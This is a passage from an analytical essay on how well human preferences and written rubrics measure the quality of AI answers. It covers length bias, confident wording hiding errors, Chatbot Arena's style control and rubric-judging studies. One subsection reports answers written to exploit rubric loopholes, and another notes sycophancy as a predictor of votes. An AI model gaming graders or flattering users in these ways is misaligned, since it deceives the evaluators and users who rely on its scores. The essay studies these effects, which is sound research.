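| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The same people who had favoured the excellent answers now chose them less than half the time. The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 41.1.

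Yang and colleagues divide the original advantage into a part that changes direction with length (L) and a part that stays the same (Q). In percentage points, the two results are

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. L is about 66% of the 20.3 points by which the excellent answers originally beat chance. Under the model, the excellent answers would have won 57% of the time if the answers had been equally long.

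Percentages aren't ideal for this calculation, because a win rate can't exceed 100% and effects must shrink as they approach it. The choice model used earlier avoids the problem by working with log-odds. It gives

c + l = ln(70.3/29.7) = 0.86

c − l = ln(43.7/56.3) = −0.25

So l is 0.56 and c, which here covers everything except length, is 0.30. Length accounts for about 65% of the advantage, and the win rate at equal length would be 58%. The choice of scale makes little difference because neither result is close to 0% or 100%.

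Sampling error matters more, since the 95% interval for the share due to length runs from about 44% to 94%. The interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the evidence that lawyers preferred the excellent answers for anything besides length is fairly weak. These intervals treat the 12 lawyers as a sample but don't account for any similarity between judgments on the same task.

Both calculations assume that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. That may be wrong if lawyers notice proportions more than word counts. In the example above, the excellent answer was originally twice as long as its rival, but the new rival was only one and a half times as long as the excellent answer, so the reversal would have been weaker than the original difference. For pairs of excellent and intermediate answers, length accounts for 64% of the log-odds if each extra word has the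 same effect. If equal proportional increases have the same effect instead, length's share rises to about 80% and the win rate at equal length falls from 60% to 55%. Assuming that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts would be reasonable if lawyers noticed only which answer was longer, as the original votes might suggest.

The calculations also assume that only length changed. Lengthening an answer could add padding that made it less useful. The excellent answer would then have won more of the reversed pairs than it otherwise would, and the calculations would underestimate the effect of length. Lengthening could also add useful analysis, in which case the calculations would attribute to length some of the effect of better substance.

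A smaller problem is that all 300 pairs contained a new answer. If the lawyers had also rejudged some unchanged pairs, the researchers could have checked how much the lawyers' choices shifted even without a new answer.

### When length carries substance

The researchers warn against treating the whole 66% as bias. A good legal memo covers exceptions, conflicting interpretations and details that a weaker one omits, so it needs more words. Completeness was also one of the six qualities that the model was instructed to vary. Comparing only answers of equal length would therefore remove part of what the researchers meant by quality.

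That defence works for the original pairs, where the excellent answers were longer because the model had tried to be more thorough. It is harder to apply to the reversed pairs, where the longer answers came from the same lower-level instructions as before, plus a word count. If lawyers chose these answers because the extra words contained real analysis, the excellent label may have identified the wrong winner in some pairs. If the extra words added little, the lawyers were rewarding length. A reader therefore can't treat a vote for the excellent answer as a measure of the six qualities without knowing what the extra words contained.

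Yang and colleagues report only the lawyers' preferences for these pairs. Rubric scores for the new answers would have helped distinguish added substance from padding by showing whether the longer answers met more criteria. That check would have been limited, though, because the original rubric scores had barely distinguished the three levels.

### Why the rubrics separated the levels so poorly

When a higher-level answer was compared with a lower-level one on a single criterion, the two received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. The remaining comparisons divided almost evenly. For example, excellent answers received more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%, so they scored higher in only 57% of the cases where the scores differed.

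The researchers made these comparisons across all the lawyers who had scored a task, so some of the differences may reflect a strict marker scoring one answer and a generous marker scoring the other. When two or more lawyers scored the same answer, the reliability of their scores was 0.442, which the researchers call moderate.

The rubrics' content may also have put them at a disadvantage. Harvey's experts wrote them to check answers to particular legal tasks, not to detect the six qualities that the researchers later varied. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of 84 criteria did correspond directly to one of the six, but most of those concerned completeness. A criterion that gives a point for identifying the right clause scores a brief mention the same as a subtle discussion.

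Some tasks also left little room for answers to differ in quality. One task was to name the form a company should file for a contested shareholder vote, and its rubric had two criteria. An intermediate answer that names the right form deserves the same score as an excellent one. A tie may then be correct, though the benchmark counts it as only half a success.

Rubrics had an easier task in the essay studies than with the legal answers. Many pupils wrote the essays, and their abilities presumably varied widely, while one model wrote all the legal answers with only a few words of its instructions changed. A rubric that separates weak writers from strong ones can still miss a difference between two competent memos. Assessors using the short rubric that did well in the English exams also judged overall level on broad skills, which is closer to a holistic comparison than checking a list of required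 points.

Penalties show another problem with using the intended order as the standard. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the average points for good content rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good ones and 10.3 for excellent ones. Deductions for faults rose faster, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, and the excellent answers scored lowest.

Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4 scored the excellent answer above the intermediate one, as intended, from 37% to 83%. For the lawyers' scores, the share rose only from 57% to 63%, so the deductions don't explain most of the human result.

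A higher benchmark score isn't necessarily an improvement, though. Longer answers have more room for errors, which would matter to a lawyer relying on a memo. If the faults GPT-5.4 penalized were real, its original rubric scores may have correctly ranked some of the answers meant to be excellent lower, and the preferences that matched the intended order may not have reflected those errors. The intended order is based only on what the researchers told the model to write, so it can't be used to determine which method was correct about those answers.

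## Experiments that change one feature of an answer

The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study compared answers that differed in six intended qualities and nearly always in length as well, so we can't tell from their votes which difference mattered. Other researchers have built pairs of answers that differ in one known respect. If raters consistently favour one version, the cause must be that difference or something that changed with it.

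### Rules for describing lecture slides

A blind student may hear a lecturer say "this term here" without learning which term. Audio description fills such gaps with a spoken account of what is on screen. In *AD4EDU*, Psychias and Gao (2026) compiled 45 rules for describing university lectures and tested whether blind and low-vision listeners prefer descriptions that follow them. They took 24 from published accessibility guidance and added 21 for situations the guidance doesn't cover.

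Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 250 controlled pairs of descriptions. In each pair, one followed the rules and the other broke a rule in one of six categories. Four blind or low-vision people judged every pair. They heard both descriptions in the same synthetic voice, in random order, and said which "would serve a blind student better" or that the two were equally good. They also judged 150 natural pairs, in which models had described the same moment in two ways with no planted fault.

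OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored the descriptions with a rubric based on the rules, giving a separate mark for each category. The table compares those marks with the raters' choices on the controlled pairs, leaving out ties in either the marks or the choices.

| Category | Example of a breach | Choices | Choices matching the rubric (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming what is pointed at | Says "The cursor moves to them" without naming the centrioles | 129 | 89.1% (83–93%) |
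| Terminology | Names Layer 1 of a diagram when the lecturer points to Layer 2 | 103 | 82.5% (74–89%) |
| Faithfulness | Adds a measurement that isn't on the slide | 75 | 60.0% (49–70%) |
| Style | Begins with "The slide shows" | 65 | 56.9% (45–68%) |
| Non-redundancy | Repeats a definition that the lecturer gives aloud | 72 | 48.6% (37–60%) |
| Length | Reads out a whole equation instead of one symbol | 97 | 16.5% (10–25%) |

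When GPT-5.5 gave the two descriptions different marks in the relevant category, it favoured the one that followed the rule at least 97.6% of the time. The match rates are therefore close to the rates at which raters chose the description that followed the rule.

The rubric predicted choices very well in two categories, but on length raters usually preferred the opposite of what it predicted, choosing the longer description in about 81 of 97 cases. Across all six rows, about 62% of the 541 choices matched the rubric. That figure alone would make the rubric look like a weak guide to preference.

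For pointing, this is the kind of evidence that Borsboom's causal account of validity requires. Breaking the rule made listeners less likely to choose a description, so their choices responded to something the rubric defines. But a preference for more information could also explain the result, since "The cursor moves to them" doesn't tell the listener what the cursor moved to. Someone who always picked the more informative description would follow the rule about pointing and break the one about length, which would produce both the highest and the lowest match rates in the table.

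Rewording an answer without changing its information made little difference to raters' preferences. Raters called the two versions equal in about half of the pairs and split fairly evenly on the rest.

The four raters often disagreed. Pairs of raters agreed on 70.4% of controlled pairs but only 52.8% of natural ones, which is close to chance. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with ties as a third possible answer, was 0.14. Differences in how often the raters called ties probably lowered it, because one called 3% of the controlled pairs equal and another 62%. Psychias and Gao can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from differing tastes, from descriptions of similar quality or from the strain of judging by ear.

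Such disagreement limits how closely any rubric could match the raters' choices. On average, the other three raters matched a given rater's choices 64.1% of the time, and two language models that judged the same pairs matched the raters' choices 65.6% and 67.4% of the time. The disagreement also makes the results in the table less certain than they look. The intervals come from a standard formula that assumes independent choices, but the same four people made all of them, and the raters who seldom called a tie contributed a disproportionate number.

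### Whether the length rule or the raters were wrong

The rules limit a concise description to 25 words by default, and the scoring lowers that limit when the lecturer pauses only briefly. A limit makes sense because descriptions interfere with the lecture. The median pause in the recordings was half a second, enough for a word or two.

In the test, however, raters heard each description by itself. As Psychias and Gao point out, a longer description never made them miss any of the lecture. ProactBench's paid raters also lost little by reading extra advice.

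In the published example of a length pair, the description that keeps to the limit has nine words and names the symbol that the lecturer is pointing to. The other also reads out the entire equation and has more than 50 words. At 150 words a minute, the first takes less than four seconds and the second more than 20. A listener in a live lecture would have to miss those 20 seconds of speech or fall behind by about as much. A recording can pause while the description plays, so the longer version would only make it take more time.

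The example also changes more than length. Psychias and Gao write that the longer version adds no information beyond what the symbol conveys, but a student who can't see the slide may learn the equation from it. Another of their rules requires a description to give an equation in words when the lecturer hasn't. Raters may have chosen the longer version because it gave the equation in words, even if they had no preference for length.

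Nobody voted while a lecture was running, so the votes don't refute the limit for live lectures. For recordings, the raters' choices look like the better guide, and a rule that penalizes reading out an unspoken equation looks too strict. To find out how long an answer can be and still be useful to students, researchers could play both versions during a lecture and test what the students understood. Psychias and Gao suggest letting each user set the length, but present this as a hypothesis based on four raters.

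### Errors that raters miss

The raters' choices matched the rubric on only 60% of decided comparisons about faithfulness, but they may have missed errors rather than tolerated them. In one pair, the faulty description gives the width of a cell's nucleus as exactly five micrometres, which the slide doesn't support. A rater who can't see the slide has little chance of knowing that, however much they care about accuracy.

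Raters miss errors even when they can look up facts. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) asked crowd workers to mark errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by chatbots, and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. To vary the tone, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two more instructions called for simple or complex language.

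The instructions could have changed how many errors the answers actually contained, so the researchers checked a smaller sample for errors themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that contained a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
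| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers counted about twice as many errors in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones, but crowd workers reported less than a third as many in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones. Crowd workers reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers and 9% for authoritative ones. Complexity had much less effect on the crowd workers' reports.

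The doubling is uncertain because the researchers' percentages fit samples of roughly 50 to 60 answers per instruction, so it may be a difference between about 6 errors and 14. The researchers also acknowledge that their own marks weren't strictly unbiased. But sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

Other raters scored the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and a third group scored how assertive they sounded. Quality and assertiveness scores correlated at 0.68, and the cautious answers had the lowest quality scores. But the hidden instructions also changed the content of the answers. Models told to be cautious refused to answer 24% of the time, compared with 3.5% without that instruction. One of them, asked how to make sloe gin, said it knew little about it and described ordinary gin instead. Such an answer deserves a low score on almost any definition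 of quality. The experiment is therefore better evidence that confident wording hides errors than that people like confidence for its own sake.

In a separate set of 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of material in the prompt had much smaller effects, and the researchers conclude that overall scores under-represent both. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they occurred in less than 1% of answers.

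The small effect of factual errors may mean that raters don't care much about facts, or that they didn't notice the mistakes. The estimate relied on errors that crowd workers had marked, and the later comparison suggests that crowd workers miss most factual errors. If many answers recorded as correct were wrong, the estimated penalty for an error would be too small.

The crowd workers also had trouble judging the criteria separately. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt. Crowd workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the prompt doesn't affect whether an answer's facts are true. This looks like the halo effect suspected in Campbell and Fiske's data on schoolchildren.

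Looking for errors also changed people's overall judgments. When crowd workers checked for the listed errors before scoring an answer, their scores tracked those errors more closely than scores from people who hadn't seen the list. Showing raters a rubric before asking for a preference would probably have a similar effect, making their preferences agree better with the rubric but weakening them as independent evidence for it.

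In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested substance against appearance by having judges rate answers that a model had written with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This fits the idea that raters penalize the flaws they can see, since anyone can spot a short answer or bad grammar, while finding a false statement takes knowledge or a search.

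### Newer models

The models in these 2023 experiments are out of date, but raters still favour longer answers from newer models, at least where the extra length may carry content. The blind and low-vision listeners chose longer descriptions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the lawyers chose Claude Opus 4.6's excellent answers much less often when the rival answers were longer.

People also accept wrong answers that come with an explanation. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people, most of them in professional jobs, GPT-5's answers to 15 questions about critical thinking. Each answer gave its reasoning and then a conclusion. In seven of the answers, the researchers left the reasoning intact and planted an error in the conclusion. Participants had an estimated 54% chance of rejecting a wrong answer of medium length, 25% for a short one and 31% for a long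 one. They did much better on correct answers, with an estimated 71% to 81% chance of accepting them.

This is weak evidence that medium length helps. The researchers didn't write each answer at several lengths, so length varied along with the question. The seven wrong answers averaged just over two questions per length group, and the questions in the medium group may have been easier. The study also measured accuracy, not preference. It does suggest that educated readers can still accept a wrong conclusion when the explanation is fluent.

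Experiments on confidence must first establish that their texts differ in confidence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) describes one way to do this. Participants compared a scientific finding written by a person with a language model's rewording of the same claim and said which sounded more confident. They didn't say which they preferred, so the results can't show whether Hosking and colleagues' finding on assertiveness, which comes from 2023 models, holds for newer ones. The effect could be smaller now if models make fewer errors that a confident tone could hide. It could also be larger, because the remaining errors are likely to be harder to catch.

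None of these experiments varied headings, bullet points or bold type by themselves, so they leave open how much visual formatting affects a choice.

### From built pairs to ordinary ones

When two answers differ in only one respect, a rater has little else on which to base a choice. If raters used length only to break ties, the longer answer would have a 100% win rate in pairs that differed only in length, but length would have no effect in pairs where one answer was clearly better. The choice model used earlier cannot represent this, because in it a given difference in length has the same effect in every pair.

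Even if that assumption holds, the effect on ordinary choices depends on how much ordinary answers differ in length. The longer lecture descriptions won 83.5% of decided comparisons, a log-odds of 1.62. If they were, say, 50 words longer on average and every word had the same effect, a ten-word difference would have a log-odds of 0.32, and the longer description would win 58% of the time.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no sign of a length preference when people chose between two answers. The chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. A narrow range of lengths might explain this, because all the answers came from one small model, Alpaca-7B, and the researchers had capped their length. They caution that the result doesn't mean people are indifferent to length in general. Equal averages could also hide opposite preferences, such as for long explanations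 and short factual replies.

Hosking and colleagues asked for scores, so their results on assertiveness may not hold for pairwise preferences. Bansal and colleagues had one group of annotators rate single answers from 1 to 7 and another group choose between the same answers in pairs. With ties counted as a third possible result, the ratings and the choices agreed in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons. Most of the mismatches involved a tie, but when neither method produced a tie, both favoured the same answer only 66% of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from using different people for each method.

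In Psychias and Gao's study, raters agreed on natural pairs at a rate near chance, which suggests that a preference seen in constructed pairs can weaken in natural ones. The raters could still have shared a moderate preference. If each rater independently chose the more popular description 62% of the time, any two would agree on about 53% of pairs, which is the rate the researchers observed.

Psychias and Gao also fitted a statistical model to the choices of three raters. The model gave a positive weight to word count and a negative weight to the rubric's mark for avoiding redundancy, and it correctly predicted 70.3% of the fourth rater's choices. But the 400 pairs included the ones built to differ in length, so the weight on word count may be weak evidence about pairs that were not built that way.

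## Statistical studies of large sets of preferences

Most of the preferences researchers have come from ordinary use, where nobody deliberately made the two answers differ in a particular way. With enough preferences, researchers can still estimate how much length and formatting influence people's choices, because those features vary from pair to pair. They can also test how well scores on written criteria predict which answer a person chose.

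### Style control on Chatbot Arena

By the summer of 2024, some readers of Chatbot Arena's leaderboard suspected that voters rewarded how responses looked. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked alongside much larger ones. LMSYS's August 2024 post *Does style matter?* introduced a correction called style control.

The correction adds four terms to the gap in strength in the Bradley-Terry model, for differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages:

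log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Each x is a relative difference. For length,

x₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so an answer of 200 words against one of 100 gives the same value, 0.33, as 2,000 words against 1,000. LMSYS then rescaled each difference so that its standard deviation was 1. Logistic regression finds the strengths and the weights (w₁ to w₄) together, choosing the values that best fit all the votes.

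Each model has its own strength, so the weight for length comes mainly from variation among votes on the same two models. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long compared with B's, the weight goes up.

| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

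The weight for length is 0.249, which means that an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between equally strong models. This equals about 43 Elo points, six times the gap between the top two models in late November 2026. The formatting weights are small by comparison. When LMSYS left length out, lists appeared to matter more than three times as much, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. A study that measured only formatting would therefore have attributed much of the effect of length to lists.

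Controlling for style changed the rankings noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMSYS at first offered style control as an option, and LMArena made it the leaderboard's default in May 2025.

### When the correction removes quality

Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of votes, a gap of 100 Elo points, and A's answers are longer by one standard deviation on average. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length, which leaves A with a lead of 57 points, or a 58% win rate at equal length. The smaller lead is the better measure of content if A pads its answers, but if they are longer because they cover exceptions that B leaves out, some of the 43 points were for substance.

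The regression can't separate these cases because it doesn't include a measure of completeness. Its estimate for length includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany length and isn't in the equation. LMSYS acknowledged that longer answers may also be better.

Style control can also remove too little of the effect of length. Some models may ramble mostly when a question confuses them. Their longest answers would then be among their worst and would lose votes, which would lower the estimated weight for length even if voters liked length for its own sake.

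The same ambiguity arises when a researcher predicts votes from rubric scores and then adds response length as a predictor. If the effect of the rubric scores shrinks, padded responses may have scored higher on the rubric, or meeting its criteria may require longer responses.

### Preferences for jokes, citations and agreement

Style control measures only the features that its designers thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) found features automatically. A sparse autoencoder, a kind of neural network, breaks the numerical representation of a text into features, only a few of which are active in any one text. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how well the feature predicts people's choices. Across seven datasets, a small number of these features provided most of the predictive power of much less transparent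 models.

Some preferences reversed from one group of people to another. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while annotators in two other datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM, disliked them. LMArena voters tended to reject refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A rubric that penalized jokes would therefore look right or wrong depending on whose votes a researcher used to check it.

Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences people express from those a dataset can measure. If the paired answers never differ on a feature, the votes cannot show whether people prefer it.

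Citations can mislead voters much as length can. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues analysed about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. A criterion based only on whether an answer cites sources would predict such votes well, perhaps better than one based on whether the sources support the claims, which would be more useful to readers.

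In an earlier regression, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted that people would choose an answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers, all from Anthropic's helpfulness data, for 23 features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The answers came from models that are now very old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer ones.

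### Predicting votes on code from criteria

A rubric can also be used to predict votes, usually by having a language model judge apply it. When the judge and the voter pick different winners, the judge may have misapplied a criterion, the rubric may omit or misweight something that matters, or the human label may be wrong because the voter was careless or was swayed by a surface feature. A single accuracy figure combines all three kinds of failure, so the informative experiments change only the judge, the rubric or the labels and keep the other two fixed.

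In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) changed how an AI judge used its criteria. They tested the change on 3,785 comparisons of computer programs from the BigCodeReward dataset, in which people had chosen one program or called a tie. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, could see evidence from running the programs, such as screenshots, and wrote new criteria for each comparison.

| How the judge reached its verdict | Matches with the human verdict |
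|---|---|
| One overall comparison, without criteria | 60.4% |
| Simple criteria, each program scored separately | 47.5% |
| Refined criteria, each program scored separately | 51.2–55.0% |
| Refined criteria, programs compared on each one | 61.8% |
| Full method | 66.3% |

People chose the first program in 45.0% of these comparisons, so a judge that always picked it would score 45%. The simplest use of criteria scored 47.5%, which is barely better.

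The rise from 47.5% to 61.8% overstates the benefit of comparing programs directly, because the direct method also had more refined criteria and a model to weigh the results. With both advantages, the method that scored programs separately reached 51.2% or 53.3%, depending on the prompt. Direct comparison therefore added roughly 8 to 11 percentage points.

A likely reason is that the separate scores were only yes or no. Two programs that both handle invalid input get the same mark, even if one does it far better. Yang and colleagues' legal rubrics also gave answers of different levels the same points on most criteria. The examiners in Benton and Gallacher's study did no worse when they marked essays separately, but they gave numerical marks, which can record smaller differences. Some of the mismatch between rubrics and votes therefore comes from coarse scoring and is weak evidence about whether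 the criteria are right.

Even with direct comparison, adding criteria raised the judge's accuracy by only 1.4 points. Most of the later gain came from showing the judge what voters liked. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the dataset and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarize how the human choices in it differed from the judge's. With this guidance and no criteria, the judge's accuracy rose to 64.4%. It was 62.2% with their criteria alone and 66.3% with both.

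The guidance makes the rubric better at predicting votes but less independent as a measure of quality. If the voters in the dataset shared a bias towards colourful output, the guidance could introduce that bias into the criteria. The criteria would then predict new votes from similar people more accurately because of the bias, rather than because they measured quality better.

The experiment also showed that the judge was biased towards the program presented first. Across individual criteria, it favoured the first program 44.4% of the time and the second 31.5% of the time. Li and colleagues repeated each comparison in the opposite order and discarded verdicts that changed. Between a quarter and a third of the verdicts did, depending on which of their counts is correct. After this filtering, the bias disappeared.

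### The better program for the wrong reasons

One of Li and colleagues' examples shows that a correct prediction can reveal little about the criteria behind it. The task was to write a program that displays Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell in a row turns on or off depending on its state and its two neighbours' states. Starting from one cell that is on, the pattern grows into an irregular triangle.

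The judge without criteria chose program A because it was simpler. The full method chose program B, which the researchers present as an improvement, citing B's coloured output, its handling of cells at the edges and its fixed-width display.

They don't mention a much more basic fault in Program A, which is that the printed version implements the wrong rule. In the table, 1 means a live cell, 0 means a dead one, and the middle digit is the cell itself.

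| Cell and its neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Program A's single live cell moves one place to the right in each generation, so the output is a diagonal line. Anyone who knew what Rule 30 looks like would notice as soon as they ran it.

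None of the five criteria that Li and colleagues list for this comparison identifies the error. The closest is whether the program applies the rule consistently, and they attribute B's advantage there to its treatment of the edges. Another criterion favors B because it lets the user change the number of generations while the program runs, although, as they point out, neither program really allows this. If the voter chose B because it drew the right pattern, the accuracy figure would count this comparison as a success even though the criteria did not include that reason.

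### Rubrics that fit preferences and rubrics that are sound

A rubric can also predict votes well and still be easy to exploit. Roy and colleagues tested nine sets of criteria both ways. An exploit counted as successful if it scored at least 7 out of 10 on a criterion while violating its purpose. These are six of the nine:

| Rubric set | Preferred answer picked | Successful exploits |
|---|---|---|
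| Auto-Rubric | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AgentEval | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| AutoRule | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| PReMISE, original | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, rewritten to resist exploits | 64.8% | 29.9% |
| PReMISE, selected to fit preferences | 68.6% | 43.2% |

AgentEval and AutoRule predicted preferences equally well, but AutoRule was far easier to exploit. Rewriting the PReMISE criteria cut successful exploits by more than a third and left accuracy almost unchanged. Ordinary pairs of answers seldom include one written to exploit a loophole, so accuracy on those pairs is a poor indicator of loopholes. The exploit rates are approximate, because when people checked 22 answers that the checking model had flagged, they agreed with it on 16.

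The rubrics also contributed less to the accuracy figures than it appears. The judges could already predict human preferences fairly well without them, and the criteria added little. Without any rubric, the judge Kimi K2.5 picked the preferred answer 70.3% or 70.5% of the time, depending on the prompt format. Its best result with a rubric was 70.5%. In one of the two formats, a smaller judge, Qwen3-32B, did better without a rubric than with any of the rubrics tested.

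Auto-Rubric had the highest average accuracy of the nine, 68.7%, yet on one dataset fewer than one of its 20 criteria applied to a typical prompt. For many prompts, a judge using this rubric would have had to decide without an applicable criterion. A researcher who reported only the accuracy could easily credit the rubric for those decisions.

To make their criteria fit preferences better, Roy and colleagues kept only those on which the preferred answer usually scored higher. Average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, but the average quality of the criteria fell from 4.21 to 3.83 on a five-point check of things such as whether each criterion covers a single behaviour and has a clear scope.

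Selecting the criteria mostly improved accuracy at predicting AI-generated preferences, which make up one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback. When DeepSeek-V3 gave a single overall verdict, the selection raised its accuracy by 9.3 points on UltraFeedback but by only 1.0 to 1.8 points on the three datasets of human choices.

### Criteria written by people

*RubricBench* isolates the rubric's contribution by having the same judge compare the same pairs with no rubric, a model-written rubric, or an expert-written rubric. The experts saw only the prompt, so they couldn't tailor their criteria to the answer people had chosen.

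| Judge | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Seven judges each agreed with the human choice 22 to 28 percentage points more often when using human-written rubrics than when using model-written ones. The judges and human labels were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the rubrics' criteria.

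In one pair, the user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric requires the answer to point out that the rate is missing and ask for it. The model-written rubric only checks the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumes. It therefore favours an answer that makes up a 3% rate over one that asks for the rate, while the human choice was the answer that asks.

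Writing more criteria didn't solve the problem. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method produced matched none of the experts'. When given two randomly chosen expert criteria for each prompt, Gemini-3-Flash matched the human choice 75.4% of the time. No model-written rubric in the main comparison reached that rate with any judge.

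These results are good evidence that human choices can follow criteria written in advance. A preference for longer answers can't explain the choices in some of the pairs, because the researchers looked for pairs where the rejected answer was at least one and a half times as long as the preferred one. They also looked for pairs where the rejected answer had better formatting or sounded more confident.

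But because of this selection, the 85% is only limited evidence about ordinary votes. A pair could qualify in this way only if the person had chosen the shorter or less polished answer. These filters would not have selected a pair in which someone picked a long, empty answer over a short, good one. The benchmark therefore probably contains too few of the votes that would be the strongest evidence against using preferences to measure quality. The same selection helps explain why DeepSeek-v3.2 did worse than chance without a rubric.

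Even with the experts' rubrics, the best judges disagreed with about 15% of the human choices. Some disagreements were judge errors. In one comparison, a criterion required complete replacement code. The judge found that answer B didn't provide it but chose B anyway for its better explanation. In another, both answers met every criterion, so the rubric gave no winner and the judge made up a tie-breaker.

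Other disagreements may come from the human labels, since *RubricBench* also attributes part of the 15% to the ambiguity of open-ended preferences. Researchers could estimate the size of that part by asking several new people to judge each disputed pair. If the new judges split evenly on a pair, no rubric could be expected to predict the original choice.

### Experts judging content and structure

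The three kinds of failure are harder to separate when the answers are long. In *SurveyLens*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied literature surveys, which summarize the research on a topic. Models used 1,000 human-written surveys to write a rubric for each of ten academic disciplines, and a Qwen model scored surveys by 11 AI systems against these rubrics. Experts then compared pairs of the AI-written surveys, judging the outline, content and references separately.

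For computer science, the rubric scores agreed with the ranking implied by seven researchers' choices on 81.0% of pairs for outlines and 70.2% for references, but only 50.6% for content, which is no better than chance. In the other nine disciplines, agreement on outlines was 83.2%.

Yet when 23 specialists from the other nine disciplines chose among three unlabelled versions of a rubric, they picked the one written for their own discipline 85.3% of the time. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the rubric captures the norms of a discipline rather than surface cues. The result does suggest that the criteria sound right to specialists, but it doesn't show that scores based on those criteria match anyone's choices, and for content in computer science they didn't.

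Guo and colleagues suggest that experts agree little about the quality of long texts, and that their choices on content depend partly on visible structure. The second explanation would be a halo effect, like the one suspected in the schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates. An expert who likes clear headings would think better of the text under them.

The experts' pace makes this plausible. The 22 specialists outside computer science who compared surveys made 1,100 comparisons, and the whole study took them about 14 hours combined, or at most 46 seconds per comparison. The surveys ranged from about a tenth to four times the length of human-written ones, which average 13,700 words. In 46 seconds, a person could skim the headings of two surveys but not read them. If the computer scientists worked at a similar speed, they too must have judged the content largely by how it looked.

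A halo effect would matter because a good outline and good content often don't go together, at least in the rubric's scores. SurveyForge, a system built to write surveys, scored 4.48 out of 5 for outlines and 3.95 for content. Qwen3-Max, a general chatbot model, scored 2.03 for outlines and 4.30 for content. An expert who preferred SurveyForge on both outline and content because its outline was better would disagree with the rubric about content.

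Comparing each expert's choice on content with their choices on outline and references would help test this. If the content choices matched the outline choices much more often than the reference choices, visible structure would be a likely cause. Some agreement between content and outline would be legitimate, though, because the content rubric includes logical organization.

The 50.6% could come from the judge, the rubric or the experts' choices. The judge, a Qwen model, gave both Qwen systems very high marks for content, which could reflect a bias towards its own family. A second model also agreed with it much less about content than about outlines. Experts with enough time to read the surveys could score their content with the rubric and then choose between them. If their scores predicted their choices, the rubric would be usable, and the problem would be the model's scoring or the earlier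 experts' haste.

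## Preferences checked against measured results

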